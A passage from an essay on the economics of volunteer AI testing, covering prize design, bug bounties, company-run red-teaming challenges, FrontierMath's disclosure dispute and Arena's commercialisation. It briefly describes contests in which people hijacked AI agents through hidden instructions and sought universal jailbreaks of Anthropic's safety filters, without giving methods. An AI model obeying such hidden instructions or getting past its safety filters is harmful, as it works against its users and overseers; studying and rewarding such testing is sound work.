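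Averages can hide large differences between contributors, however. A specialist who thought they had a one-in-five chance at $5,000 would have expected an average of $1,000 for an afternoon's work, and people often overrate their chances. The prizes also gave people a reason to tell others about the project. Money may therefore explain much of the effort by a few strong contributors, but it cannot explain most of everyone else's.

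In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, an economist describes writing questions for the exam. The economist won no money but valued the chance to learn what the best models could and couldn't do and "to get my name on an important paper". The work was sometimes frustrating, because often several models got a question wrong but then another got it right, which ruled the question out. The economist's son suggested a type of calculation that every model got wrong, but the human judges decided it was too simple.

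The other contributor had 14 questions accepted and won $500 in total, or about $36 a question. On a web page also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, this contributor mentions both the prize and a lower Erdős number, mathematicians' half-serious measure of how many shared papers separate someone from the prolific Paul Erdős. Being a co-author with Richard Stanley had brought it down to 3. People whose questions all failed are less likely to write about it, so neither account is typical of everyone who tried.

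An organiser without $500,000 can still offer co-authorship, which gives a contributor a definite reward however many others succeed. But reviewing the questions also takes a lot of time. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, so 13,000 questions needed between 13,000 and 39,000 reviews. At 20 minutes each, that would be about 4,300 to 13,000 hours. A prize for questions that models get wrong also attracts questions whose supplied answers are incorrect, because a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong. The organiser should find reviewers before announcing the prize.

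### How many people should enter a contest

The only entrant in a contest has little reason to try hard. If there are a thousand entrants, they may also see little point in trying hard, because each has such a small chance of winning. In some economists' models, the ideal number of entrants is therefore two, but most organisers of AI contests admit as many people as they can.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, found that adding competitors can help or hurt, depending on the problem. They studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a site where skilled programmers compete to solve problems. The site often gave the same problem to groups of different sizes, which let the researchers compare small and large contests directly. Scores were generally lower in larger groups, which is consistent with people trying less hard. But larger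 groups were also more likely to include someone who found an exceptionally good approach. The loss of effort mattered more on straightforward problems. The wider range of approaches mattered more on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where extra rivals also discouraged people less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that increasing a contest from 5 entrants to 20 cuts each person's chance of success by a third.

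| | Each person's chance, 5 entrants | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each person's chance, 20 entrants | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 60% | 99% | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Hard, uncertain task | 3% | 14% | 2% | 33% |

For the routine task, the organiser gains almost nothing and has 15 more entries to check, but for the hard one, the chance of success more than doubles. As an example of a hard task, Boudreau and colleagues cite the dome of Florence's cathedral. In 1418 the city invited anyone to propose a way to build it, and the winner was Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. The lawyer who came top on the original Gray Swan Arena was a similarly unlikely winner.

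This evidence applies best to a contest to find one new way to make a robust model fail. It applies less well to writing a benchmark, because the organiser needs hundreds of good questions and many of them would be worse if everyone put in less effort. Rewards that do not depend on beating other people, such as co-authorship for every accepted question, avoid much of this problem because the organiser can recruit widely without reducing each person's chance of a reward.

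### One large prize or many small ones

Boudreau and colleagues summarise a theory that a single prize works well when entrants have similar ability and do not mind risk, while several prizes work better when entrants differ in ability and dislike risk. AI testers differ widely in ability, so the theory favours several prizes for most volunteer projects.

A hypothetical contest shows who gains from each arrangement. The organiser has $20,000 and 100 entrants, and the strongest and median entrants are each deciding whether to put in ten more hours.

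- For a single prize, those hours would raise the strongest entrant's chance from 15% to 25%, and the median entrant's from 0.1% to 0.2%.
- For one of 40 equal awards, they would raise the strongest entrant's chance from 95% to 98%, and the median entrant's from 15% to 35%.
- With one main prize and 20 smaller awards for the runners-up, the chances of the main prize would rise as before. The median entrant's chance of a smaller award would rise from 5% to 15%. The strongest entrant's would fall from 75% to 70%, because that person would come first more often.

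| Prizes | Value of ten more hours to the strongest entrant | Value to the median entrant |
|---|---|---|
| One of $20,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| 40 of $500 | $15 | $100 |
| One of $10,000 and 20 of $500 | $975 | $60 |

With a single prize, an extra hour of work is worth $200 to the strongest entrant and $2 to the median entrant. Equal awards give the median entrant more incentive than the strongest, who is almost certain to win anyway and may as well stop early. Compared with a single prize, the mixed arrangement keeps about half of the strongest entrant's incentive and triples the median entrant's. Humanity's Last Exam similarly spent half its prize money on the top 50 questions and half on the next 500.

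If the organiser wants people to return, the median entrant matters more than in a one-off contest, because most beginners start near the middle or below it. A small award for a person's first valid finding might help, as long as it isn't insultingly small. But even in the most generous row, the median entrant earns only $10 an hour, so enjoyment or learning will have to provide the rest of the motivation.

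Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest offered much more. Kahn reports that it had $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. New tasks came out each week until 2 November, a schedule that gives latecomers something new to try and regulars a reason to return.

Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that more entrants would help, because the task is difficult and uncertain. Finding them is harder, because a large prize can draw skilled people away from other projects but cannot make a beginner skilled in a fortnight. The $300,000 pool would come to $20 each if it were shared among the 15,000 people in Gray Swan's chat group. How an organiser divides the pool matters to potential entrants as well as its size, since the same money could fund 30 prizes of $10,000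 or 600 of $500.

### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty, unlike a contest, has no closing date. In 2020 a group of AI researchers proposed that developers try such bounties for bias and safety problems as well as for security. They argued that outsiders had too little reason to look for these problems and no formal way to report them. They warned that a programme would first have to decide how to judge reports, how much to pay for flaws of different severity and when to make the flaws public.

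Several organisers have since paid for reports of unwanted model behaviour, mostly through contests and other time-limited events. Rewards at DEF CON in 2024 averaged $37 a report, and Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 offered money to people who could get past a model's safeguards.

Rewards for security flaws are far larger. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for flaws in its software (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. The basic limit for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Few people will ever receive that much, so most researchers will be more affected by the change to the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average.

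Smaller programmes could copy some of OpenAI's practices. OpenAI pays more for clear, well-documented reports, which save its engineers time. Its five-level loyalty scheme gives researchers a reason to come back by offering larger bonuses at higher levels. When it changed its reward rules, it also paid the difference to people whose rewards from the previous 30 days would have been higher under the new rules. Without a promise of such back payments, researchers who expected an increase would do best to hold reports back until it came.

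Harmful behaviour by a model is harder to price than a security flaw.

| | Security flaw | Harmful model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer reproduce it? | Usually, by following the same steps | Only some of the time, because a model may answer the same question differently |
| Is it new? | Engineers can often trace two reports to one fault in the code | Two quite different conversations may exploit the same weakness |
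| How serious is it? | It depends on what an attacker could read, change or shut down | It depends on who is asking, and what they could have learned elsewhere |
| When is it fixed? | When the steps stop working | Further training may make it rarer without ending it |

If an organiser pays for every harmful answer, people will submit the same weakness in many different wordings. Paying only for the first report of each weakness means somebody has to decide whether two reports describe the same one, and the people who don't get paid will often disagree. The 2020 proposal suggested paying for some findings even when nobody knows how to fix them, because users still benefit from a warning. This is sensible, but the organiser can then no longer use a fix as a convenient test of whether a report was worth the money.

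An organiser can make the rules clearer by paying for a type of failure instead of a single answer. For example, the rules might offer $500 for a failure that appears in at least seven of ten fresh conversations and that no earlier report describes, and another $100 if it appears in a second language. The rules should include two or three sample reports with the reward each would earn. Two reviewers could score each report separately and, if they disagree, ask a third person to decide.

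Even with clear rules, the contributor takes most of the risk. Suppose a bounty pays $5,000, a search takes 40 hours and has a 30% chance of finding a valid flaw, and half of all valid findings duplicate an earlier report. The expected reward is 0.3 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $750, or about $19 an hour, and 85% of searches earn nothing. Professionals can spread this risk over many searches, but a volunteer who tries once a year cannot. Partial payment for duplicates that arrive within a few days of the first report would help, as would a public list of reported flaws, once it is safe to publish.

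Organisers risk an unexpectedly large bill, particularly now that AI systems can write hundreds of reports. A charity with $20,000 can pay for at most 40 findings at $500 each. It should publish this limit at the start and keep the remaining balance up to date, because a participant may be 30 hours into a search when the money runs out.

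## Asking people to test a company's product

A charity that runs out of prize money can expect some sympathy from its testers, but a company worth $150 billion can't, because they know it could afford to hire them. People still test companies' products for free, often in large numbers, but company ownership affects everything they weigh when deciding whether to take part.

### What ownership does to the sum

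The current benefit, the first term in Lerner and Tirole's condition, is usually lower when volunteers test a company's product, because the company keeps much of the gain. Correcting a public benchmark helps every researcher who uses it, whereas finding a flaw in a chatbot may help its users but also gives the company a better product to sell and perhaps saves it a tester's wages. Volunteers also get less of the reputation for generosity that Bénabou and Tirole describe, because giving time to a rich company may only look naive. Payment is therefore probably less likely to crowd out volunteers' motivation here than in a charity's project, because less of that motivation comes from generosity.

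Testing takes volunteers more effort when they cannot see inside the system. An open-source programmer who finds a fault can read the code, fix it and, if the maintainers reject the fix, publish a separate version. Someone testing a closed model sees only its answers, so they have to work out the cause of a fault through repeated attempts, and the company may change the model between attempts.

Testers also depend on the company to fix the faults they find. Seeing a reported fault fixed seems to help keep newcomers in open source, but an organiser can't offer that experience to people testing a company's product unless the company cooperates.

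Fixing a flaw can make it harder for the volunteer who found it to benefit later. A good benchmark question may stay in use for a year or more, but a red-teamer can no longer demonstrate a flaw to an employer once the company has fixed it. If the company also controls publication, the employer may never hear of the finding.

Several benefits can outweigh these losses. A famous product brings a large audience, and early access lets people try something their friends can't. Some testers hope the company will hire them, as Pangea hired Joey Melo. A fix to a popular product can protect far more people than a better benchmark would.

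In an invented example, a volunteer can spend ten hours, worth $150, testing a company's chatbot or improving a public benchmark. The volunteer values the benchmark improvement at $50 and a fix to the chatbot at $100, because so many people use the chatbot. But the volunteer thinks a fix is only 20% likely if the company promises nothing, and 90% likely if it has agreed to report back on every finding.

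| | Public benchmark | Chatbot, no promises, findings secret | Chatbot, company reports back and allows publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and access | $60 | $80 | $80 |
| Satisfaction from helping | $50 | $20 | $90 |
| Time | −$150 | −$150 | −$150 |
| Credit and job prospects | $70 | $10 | $80 |
| **Sum** | **+$30** | **−$40** | **+$100** |

The volunteer would choose the chatbot over the benchmark if the company offered good terms, but not if the terms were bad. An organiser can't change who owns the chatbot, but can often negotiate the terms.

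### The Sora protest

In November 2024, OpenAI had not yet released Sora, its system for making videos from written descriptions, but it had given about 300 artists free early access. On 26 November, some of them put up a web page where anyone could use it. They had shared access to Sora rather than the model itself, so OpenAI could still shut off that access (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). After about three hours, OpenAI shut it off for every artist in the programme. By then the public had made 217 videos (Elwes, 2024, *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*).

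The protesters, Elwes, Akten and colleagues, set out their complaints in an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but they felt it mainly wanted publicity. They objected that hundreds of artists were finding faults and giving feedback without pay, while only a few would win a screening of their films. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. They said they did not object to AI as a tool for art.

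An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that taking part was voluntary and that the artists did not have to use Sora or give feedback. The spokesperson added that artists had helped the company choose features and safeguards, and that OpenAI would keep supporting them with grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI said it required only that artists use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. This is hard to reconcile with the approval rule, unless OpenAI counted unapproved videos as confidential.

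OpenAI's reply deals with the lack of pay better than with the broken expectations. An artist who disliked working for nothing could stop. But artists who joined to criticise the product, and then found they needed permission to show what it did, had not fully chosen that arrangement.

Boucher (2024), in *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, was less sympathetic. He thought the invitation to artists was obviously partly for publicity and wondered why the protesters had signed up, but he still wanted companies to pay artists and listen to their feedback. Another early tester, writing in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), agreed with many of the protesters' points but disliked their portrayal of the artists as "naïve pawns". The protesters' letter lists fewer than twenty names, plus an unknown number of anonymous testers, so it is weak evidence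 of what most of the 300 thought.

The protesters knew they were giving up their access and any place in future OpenAI programmes. The access would soon have lost much of its value anyway, because OpenAI launched Sora to the public about two weeks later. Early access is a poor reward for long-term volunteers because it runs out just as the company starts to earn money from their work. Their influence on the product can also disappear if the company drops the product. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

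### Anthropic's challenge in 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the filters that check what users ask its chatbot and what the chatbot answers, and that block dangerous material. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier test, with rewards of up to $15,000, in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None of them achieved the goal of finding one method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions.

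On 3 February, Anthropic opened an improved version to everyone for a week, with eight questions and no prize. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* reports criticism that the company was getting the public to do its security work. One Twitter user wrote: "So you're having the community do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a single general method. Anthropic gave no reason for adding the prizes, so it is unclear whether the complaints influenced the decision.

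| Result of the public challenge | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 339 |
| Total time | About 3,700 hours |
| Average time per participant | About 11 hours |
| Winning entries | 4, one of them from a team of two |
| Total paid | $55,000 |
| Average payment per hour | About $15 |
| Participants who won nothing | About 335, or 99% |

The average of $15 an hour doesn't reflect what anyone earned, because almost everyone earned nothing and the winners shared an amount that would be good pay for several weeks of work. The share who earned nothing may be even higher, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level and may leave out anyone who tried that level and failed.

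The average also includes $25,000 in unannounced rewards. Anthropic had promised only $30,000, or about $8 an hour, and decided afterwards to reward two more people who had passed every level but missed the announced prizes. People who started on the first day had no reason to expect any money. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 339 participants started before it announced the prizes, which would have helped show how much the money mattered.

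This was cheap for Anthropic. The 3,700 hours would have cost $740,000 at $200 an hour, the rate cybersecurity professionals earned in one of the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed. That overstates the saving, since many of the hours presumably went on beginners' failed attempts. However, the public challenge produced a method that worked on every question, which the earlier test had not. The filters and questions differed, so this doesn't prove that an open crowd is better, but it fits Boudreau and colleagues' finding that more entrants help most on hard, uncertain problems.

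Anthropic treated participants well in other ways. It left the filters unchanged all week, so nobody's method stopped working halfway through. It published the results three days after the challenge ended and later added the winners' names. One winner, Valen Tagliabue, had already won the first HackAPrompt contest. His success suggests that the prize money in such contests may go mostly to people who are already well known.

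Anthropic also judged whether its own product had failed. It decided that one winner's method was general, another's was borderline and the other two were not general enough. It had published guidelines beforehand, and its decisions may well have been right, but losing entrants would find them easier to accept from someone outside the company.

### What FrontierMath's question writers knew

Paying people doesn't prevent every dispute about a company's role. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Some of the people who wrote the problems felt misled, even though they were paid. A job advertisement offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch AI contractor called Meemi.

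| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | OpenAI commissions 300 problems. Epoch AI tells some writers that an AI company is paying, but does not name it. |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI announces the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch AI publicly thanks OpenAI for its support. |
| January 2025 | Meemi complains. Epoch AI apologises, then explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems and can see most of the solutions. |

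The o3 result got a lot of attention because earlier models had scored less than 2% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats Meemi's account that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 result was announced. That is probably too sweeping, since Epoch AI had told some of them about funding from an AI company. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

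Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied to Meemi that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing who was paying or that OpenAI could see the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both explanations can be true, because Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying without naming OpenAI, but it told only some of them.

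The lack of disclosure probably affected some people's decisions to contribute. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered if they had known about OpenAI's special access, according to AiNews. This account is secondhand and covers only six people, but they had all contributed without knowing about the access.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Commenters on Meemi's post pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by running it on many experimental versions of a model and keeping whatever changes raise the score. Someone who wrote a question to warn the public about dangerous abilities might then have helped the company develop them. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, denied that the company had used the data to guide the development of o3 at all, and no evidence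 has emerged that it did. But contributors had no way to check, and one wrote under the post that even a written promise would therefore not be very reassuring.

Withholding information from a company is safer than relying on its promises. Epoch AI said it was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He had a point, since a company could hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems, but that would take deliberate effort and several people would know about it.

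Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start. Its web page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. The page also reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and corrected or removed them in June 2026. Secrecy probably made these errors harder to find, because few outsiders could check the problems. But some secrecy would have been necessary whoever funded the benchmark, because publishing the problems would have let every company train on them.

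A month later, Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark of unsolved problems. It developed and owns this one by itself, according to its *About FrontierMath*, and sells the answer-checking programs to anyone. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. Mathematicians whose problems pass the first discussion are offered a paid contract, according to the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown. A contributor's work may still help OpenAI, but contributors can find that out before they agree.

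### Which kinds of control put people off

Companies support a lot of open-source software, and many volunteers work alongside company employees without complaint. In *Inflow and Retention in OSS Communities with Commercial Involvement*, Zhou, Mockus and colleagues (2016) compared three open-source programs for running business applications on servers. Full company control and heavy company involvement were associated with fewer outsiders joining but better retention. Where companies shared control, however, more outsiders joined even as the companies became more involved.

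An organiser who tracked only the return rate would misread this pattern. If full control raised the return rate from 30% to 50% but cut new recruits from 200 to 100 a round, the number of active contributors would settle at 200 instead of 286.

Three projects can't show that control caused the difference, because a program's popularity also changes over time. A survey by Spaeth, von Krogh and He (2015), *Perceived Firm Attributes and Intrinsic Motivation in Sponsored Open Source Software Projects*, is consistent with that explanation. Volunteers had more intrinsic motivation when they saw the sponsoring company as open and as a credible member of the community. However, people who already enjoy a project may think better of its sponsor because they enjoy it.

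Company control should matter more in AI testing than in open source. Open-source licences let volunteers leave with a copy of the code if the company behaves badly, so even a company with full control has to be somewhat careful. If the Sora artists left, they couldn't take a copy of the model with them.

The three AI cases suggest that volunteers mind some kinds of control much more than others. Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the rules and judged the entries, and hundreds of people still took part. The Sora artists objected to control over what they could show other people, and FrontierMath's writers objected to not knowing who would see their work. A company can probably keep control of its product and even of the contest, as long as it is open about the arrangement and lets people talk about what they find. This is only a reasonable guess, because the cases involved very different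 people and tasks.

### Whether unpaid testing is exploitation

The first objection to unpaid testing is that the company gains more than it gives. The artists who tested Sora did work that companies often pay for, and their names made the product look respectable. Unpaid testing may also reduce the demand for paid testers. It excludes people who can't afford to work for free, and they may be the most likely to notice how a product fails poorer users.

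The case for unpaid testing is that adults can decide how to spend their own time. Many volunteers enjoy the work, learn from it or get access they value more than a small fee. Software companies have relied on unpaid feedback for decades, as Boucher notes, and most people who report a crash don't feel exploited. The public also gains if the company fixes the problems testers find.

How much the public gains depends on what the company would have done without volunteers. Suppose a flaw would cost the company $50,000 in lost business and other people $500,000 through fraud. If finding it takes $80,000 of work, the company has no commercial reason to look, and volunteers who find it protect people who would otherwise be defrauded. If the same flaw would cost the company $1 million, it would pay for the search itself, and volunteers would mostly save it $80,000.

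Volunteers can do the most good by testing what the company has least reason to test, such as languages with few paying customers or harms to people who don't use the product. An organiser can ask the company what its staff have already tested and assign volunteers to other areas. Perhaps the law should make companies pay for these harms, and free testing may make such a law seem less urgent. But people who face the harm now would not be better off if volunteers waited for the law to change.

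Whether a company pays testers is also a separate question from whether it is honest with them. FrontierMath paid its problem writers, and some still had good reason to complain, while people who joined Anthropic's challenge on its first day knew they would not be paid. It is hard to call an enjoyable hour of testing on clear terms, as at DEF CON, exploitation. Months of skilled work come much closer to exploitation when the company would otherwise have hired someone to do it and the tester needs the company's permission to show the results.

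### Invited testers and open contests

A company can avoid some of these arguments by choosing outside testers itself. In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes two parts. The first is gifts to 18 university research groups on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. The second is a network of specialists who will help test systems directly, for example in languages or technical subjects that Microsoft's team doesn't know well.

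Two of the 18 recipients have disclosed how much they received. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that a group at the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for one of its groups. If all 18 received that much, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total. A gift of $25,000 might pay for a few months of a student's work, so it supports existing research more than it creates new research.

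The gifts avoid the worst feature of the Sora programme, because the researchers don't have to produce anything for Microsoft. A group that hopes for another gift may still hesitate to embarrass the company. Invitations also tend to go to people the company already knows. Emily Tseng, who leads the Washington group, had previously worked on AI safety as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft. She may have been an excellent choice, but a self-taught tester with no university post could not have received this money.

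Microsoft still runs open contests. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* describes Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, in which researchers could submit flaws in products including the Copilot AI assistant between August and October 2025. Microsoft would invite the top participants to a live event at its headquarters in spring 2026. It also encouraged people to publish their findings once it had fixed the flaws.

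Invited specialists can examine unreleased systems and handle dangerous information, and a company can give them time and background that it couldn't give to thousands of strangers. Open contests find people nobody would have thought to invite, like the Melbourne lawyer who came top on the original Gray Swan Arena. Because the two kinds of testing are useful for different things, EXTRA hasn't replaced open testing so far, though it might start to if Microsoft gave its specialists the most interesting systems and left the public with old ones. Organisers of open events should ask companies for at least one current system each year and a way to recommend good volunteers for invited work.

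### Terms to get from the company

An organiser has the most bargaining power before the company announces the event, and very little once volunteers have signed up. The table lists terms to get in writing before volunteers sign up. Protection from lawsuits and account bans needs a separate agreement.

| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Funding and ownership | Every volunteer can learn, before starting, who is paying, who will own the submissions and who can read them. |
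| Use of submissions | The company lists its intended uses, including training and advertising, and asks again before adding another. |
| Publication | Volunteers may publish a finding once the company has fixed it, or after 90 days if it has not. The company may ask them to leave out dangerous details but may not approve their opinions. |
| Replies | The company says within two weeks whether a finding is valid, and later whether it has fixed it. |
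| Proof of work | The company confirms each valid finding in a dated statement that the volunteer can show to employers after the flaw, or the product, has gone. |
| A stable system | The system stays the same during a contest, or the company announces each change. |
| Judging | Someone outside the company settles disputed cases. |
| Rewards | The company announces them before the start. If it raises them later, people who have already succeeded get the increase too. |
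| Access | The company pays for use of the system, and does not cut off everyone because one person broke the rules. |

Most of these terms are easy for a company to accept. Publication will probably be the hardest to get, because the company risks bad press. It may agree more easily if several competitors take part on the same terms, since no single company then looks uniquely bad. Eight organisations' models were tested this way at DEF CON in 2023. A company that objects to 90 days may have a good technical reason, and the organiser can agree to a longer period with a fixed end.

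The organiser can compromise on reply times or the judge, but should not give up the terms on funding and publication. Without those terms, volunteers can't make an informed choice about joining or show anyone their work. If the company refuses both, the organiser can test a model that anyone may download and run. It will often be less capable than the company's best model, but nobody can withdraw it halfway through or demand to approve the results.

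## What changes when the testing platform becomes a company

Arena (a different site from the Gray Swan Arena) opened in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena. It sold nothing then, but it now sells analysis of its visitors' votes to the companies whose models those visitors rank. The visitors still do much the same thing as they did at the start. The site's history is useful to organisers considering turning a volunteer project into a business, because most of what happened, including the promises made, is on record.

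### What a voter gets

Arena calls each comparison of two anonymous answers a battle. The site names the models once the visitor votes, and Arena says only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. The visitor pays nothing for the answers, which may come from some of the strongest models on the market or from models not yet on sale.

In Lerner and Tirole's terms, nearly all of the voter's reward is current benefit rather than delayed payoff, since voters get no individual credit in the ranking. But voting takes so little effort that a visit can be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't care about AI evaluation.

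A voter has already received an answer in return, but someone who spends five hours writing a benchmark question unpaid has donated that work, and may feel cheated if the organiser later sells it. Arena also had volunteers who donated their effort, such as those who tested its new site in 2025, reported over 40 faults and sent in more than 1,000 suggestions. They had more reason than voters to mind when the project became a business.

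LMArena, as the company was then called, argued that because it doesn't pay for votes, they come from intrinsic motivation. This is partly right. Free models bring people to the site, but they can use the models without voting. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. People who vote presumably want to know which model they preferred, or like to help.

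### From research project to business

The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who built the site had released their own chatbot and wanted a scientific way to answer people who doubted that it was any good. *Building the Future* (Balkansky and Reeder) describes the project in 2024, when it had over a million monthly users. It did not sell its data and relied on donations and free credits for running the models. The team hesitated to take anything more from AI companies for fear of losing their independence. They often worked until 4 a.m. and still could not keep up, so the project had to change, though becoming a company was not the only option.

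| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The project becomes a company |
| May 2025 | It announces $100 million from investors |
| September 2025 | It launches a paid service, AI Evaluations |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | It reports annualised revenue of $100 million, up from $30 million in December |
| October 2026 | It raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

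When it announced the company, LMArena admitted that it had not fully worked out the business model. Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts the company's value a month later at $600 million. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the next round, dates the $1.7 billion valuation to 6 January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October figures.

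AI Evaluations gives AI companies and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models did with Arena's voters and samples of the feedback. Customers pay according to how much testing they use. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) points out that the $100 million in annualised revenue could fall quickly if AI companies tested less, because the figure scales a recent period up to a year. According to Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, Arena has also used more than 5 million votes to train a product that picks a model for each question.

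Sharing this money among the voters would not achieve much. Sacra counts 10 million visitors in June 2026, so one month's share of the $100 million would be about 83 cents each. Similarly small payments discouraged the students Gneezy and Rustichini studied, and free use of the models is probably worth much more to most people.

Voters care more about where the money comes from than how much there is. Between 2024 and 2026, the project went from depending on donors to depending on AI companies that care a great deal about where their models rank.

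### The promises and the current policy

LMArena made its main promises in 2025, when it announced the company, the investment and the paid service. The table compares these promises with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Promise | Current policy |
|---|---|
| The same method for every model, with no preferential treatment | New and leading public models may appear in more battles. The scoring formula corrects for this. |
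| A "sizable portion" of testing for public and open-source models | Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% include two. Open-source models have no minimum of their own. |
| Open methods | The ranking code is public, and a log has recorded changes of method since July 2025. |
| "Key datasets" stay public | Arena releases "a fraction" of its data and sets no minimum. |

Arena has kept its promise about methods best, and its record on data is weaker. In January 2026 LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 publicly released battle records, or about one record for every 345 votes. Arena claims in its policy that anyone can audit the ranking with the public data. With these records, an outsider can check that the formula works, but not that the full set of votes produces the published ranking.

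The project seems to have shared more data before it became a company. A 2025 study used the results, without the questions, of about 1.9 million earlier battles from data files the project had posted. The two kinds of record may not be fully comparable, but the difference is large.

The 20% rule also means that up to 80% of battles may include a model that is not public. Arena privately sends the results for such a model, along with the conversations, to the company that owns it, after using software to remove personal details. The policy gives no figure for how many battles actually include a non-public model.

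### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

The most detailed criticism of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), came out in April 2025, the month the project became a company. The paper combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. The others came from universities and a research institute. Cohere's interest is more a reason to read the paper carefully than to dismiss it, because most of the figures come from data that other people can check.

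The records end five months before Arena began selling AI Evaluations, so the service's paying customers did not cause any problems in the period the records cover.

The paper is mainly about private testing, in which an AI company enters several versions of an unreleased model under code names, sees all the scores, and releases the version it likes best. For January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

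Choosing the best of several scores raises the published one even if the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, and assuming that luck follows the usual bell curve, publishing the best score has this effect:

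| Identical copies entered | Average gain from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 16 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that a gap of this size between identical copies was normal statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit the noise if it can pick its highest score. LMArena's better argument was that the advantage from luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a model gains 20 points by luck and then receives three times as many fresh votes, only about 5 of those points remain. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero. It also made the seemingly fair objection that a simulation showing much larger gains depended on how different the versions were assumed to be.

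But the versions that companies test do differ, and fresh votes don't remove real differences. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks it is good when testing helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the company finds the version that Arena's voters like best, which may be no better at anything else. Both effects are possible, and people can't tell them apart from a ranking based only on votes.

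Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the company's first reply on Twitter did not address the unpublished scores. Those scores matter to voters too, because a vote on a model version that its developer later drops helps the developer but adds nothing to the public ranking. Such a vote contributes much less to a public good than the voter may think.

### Who received the votes

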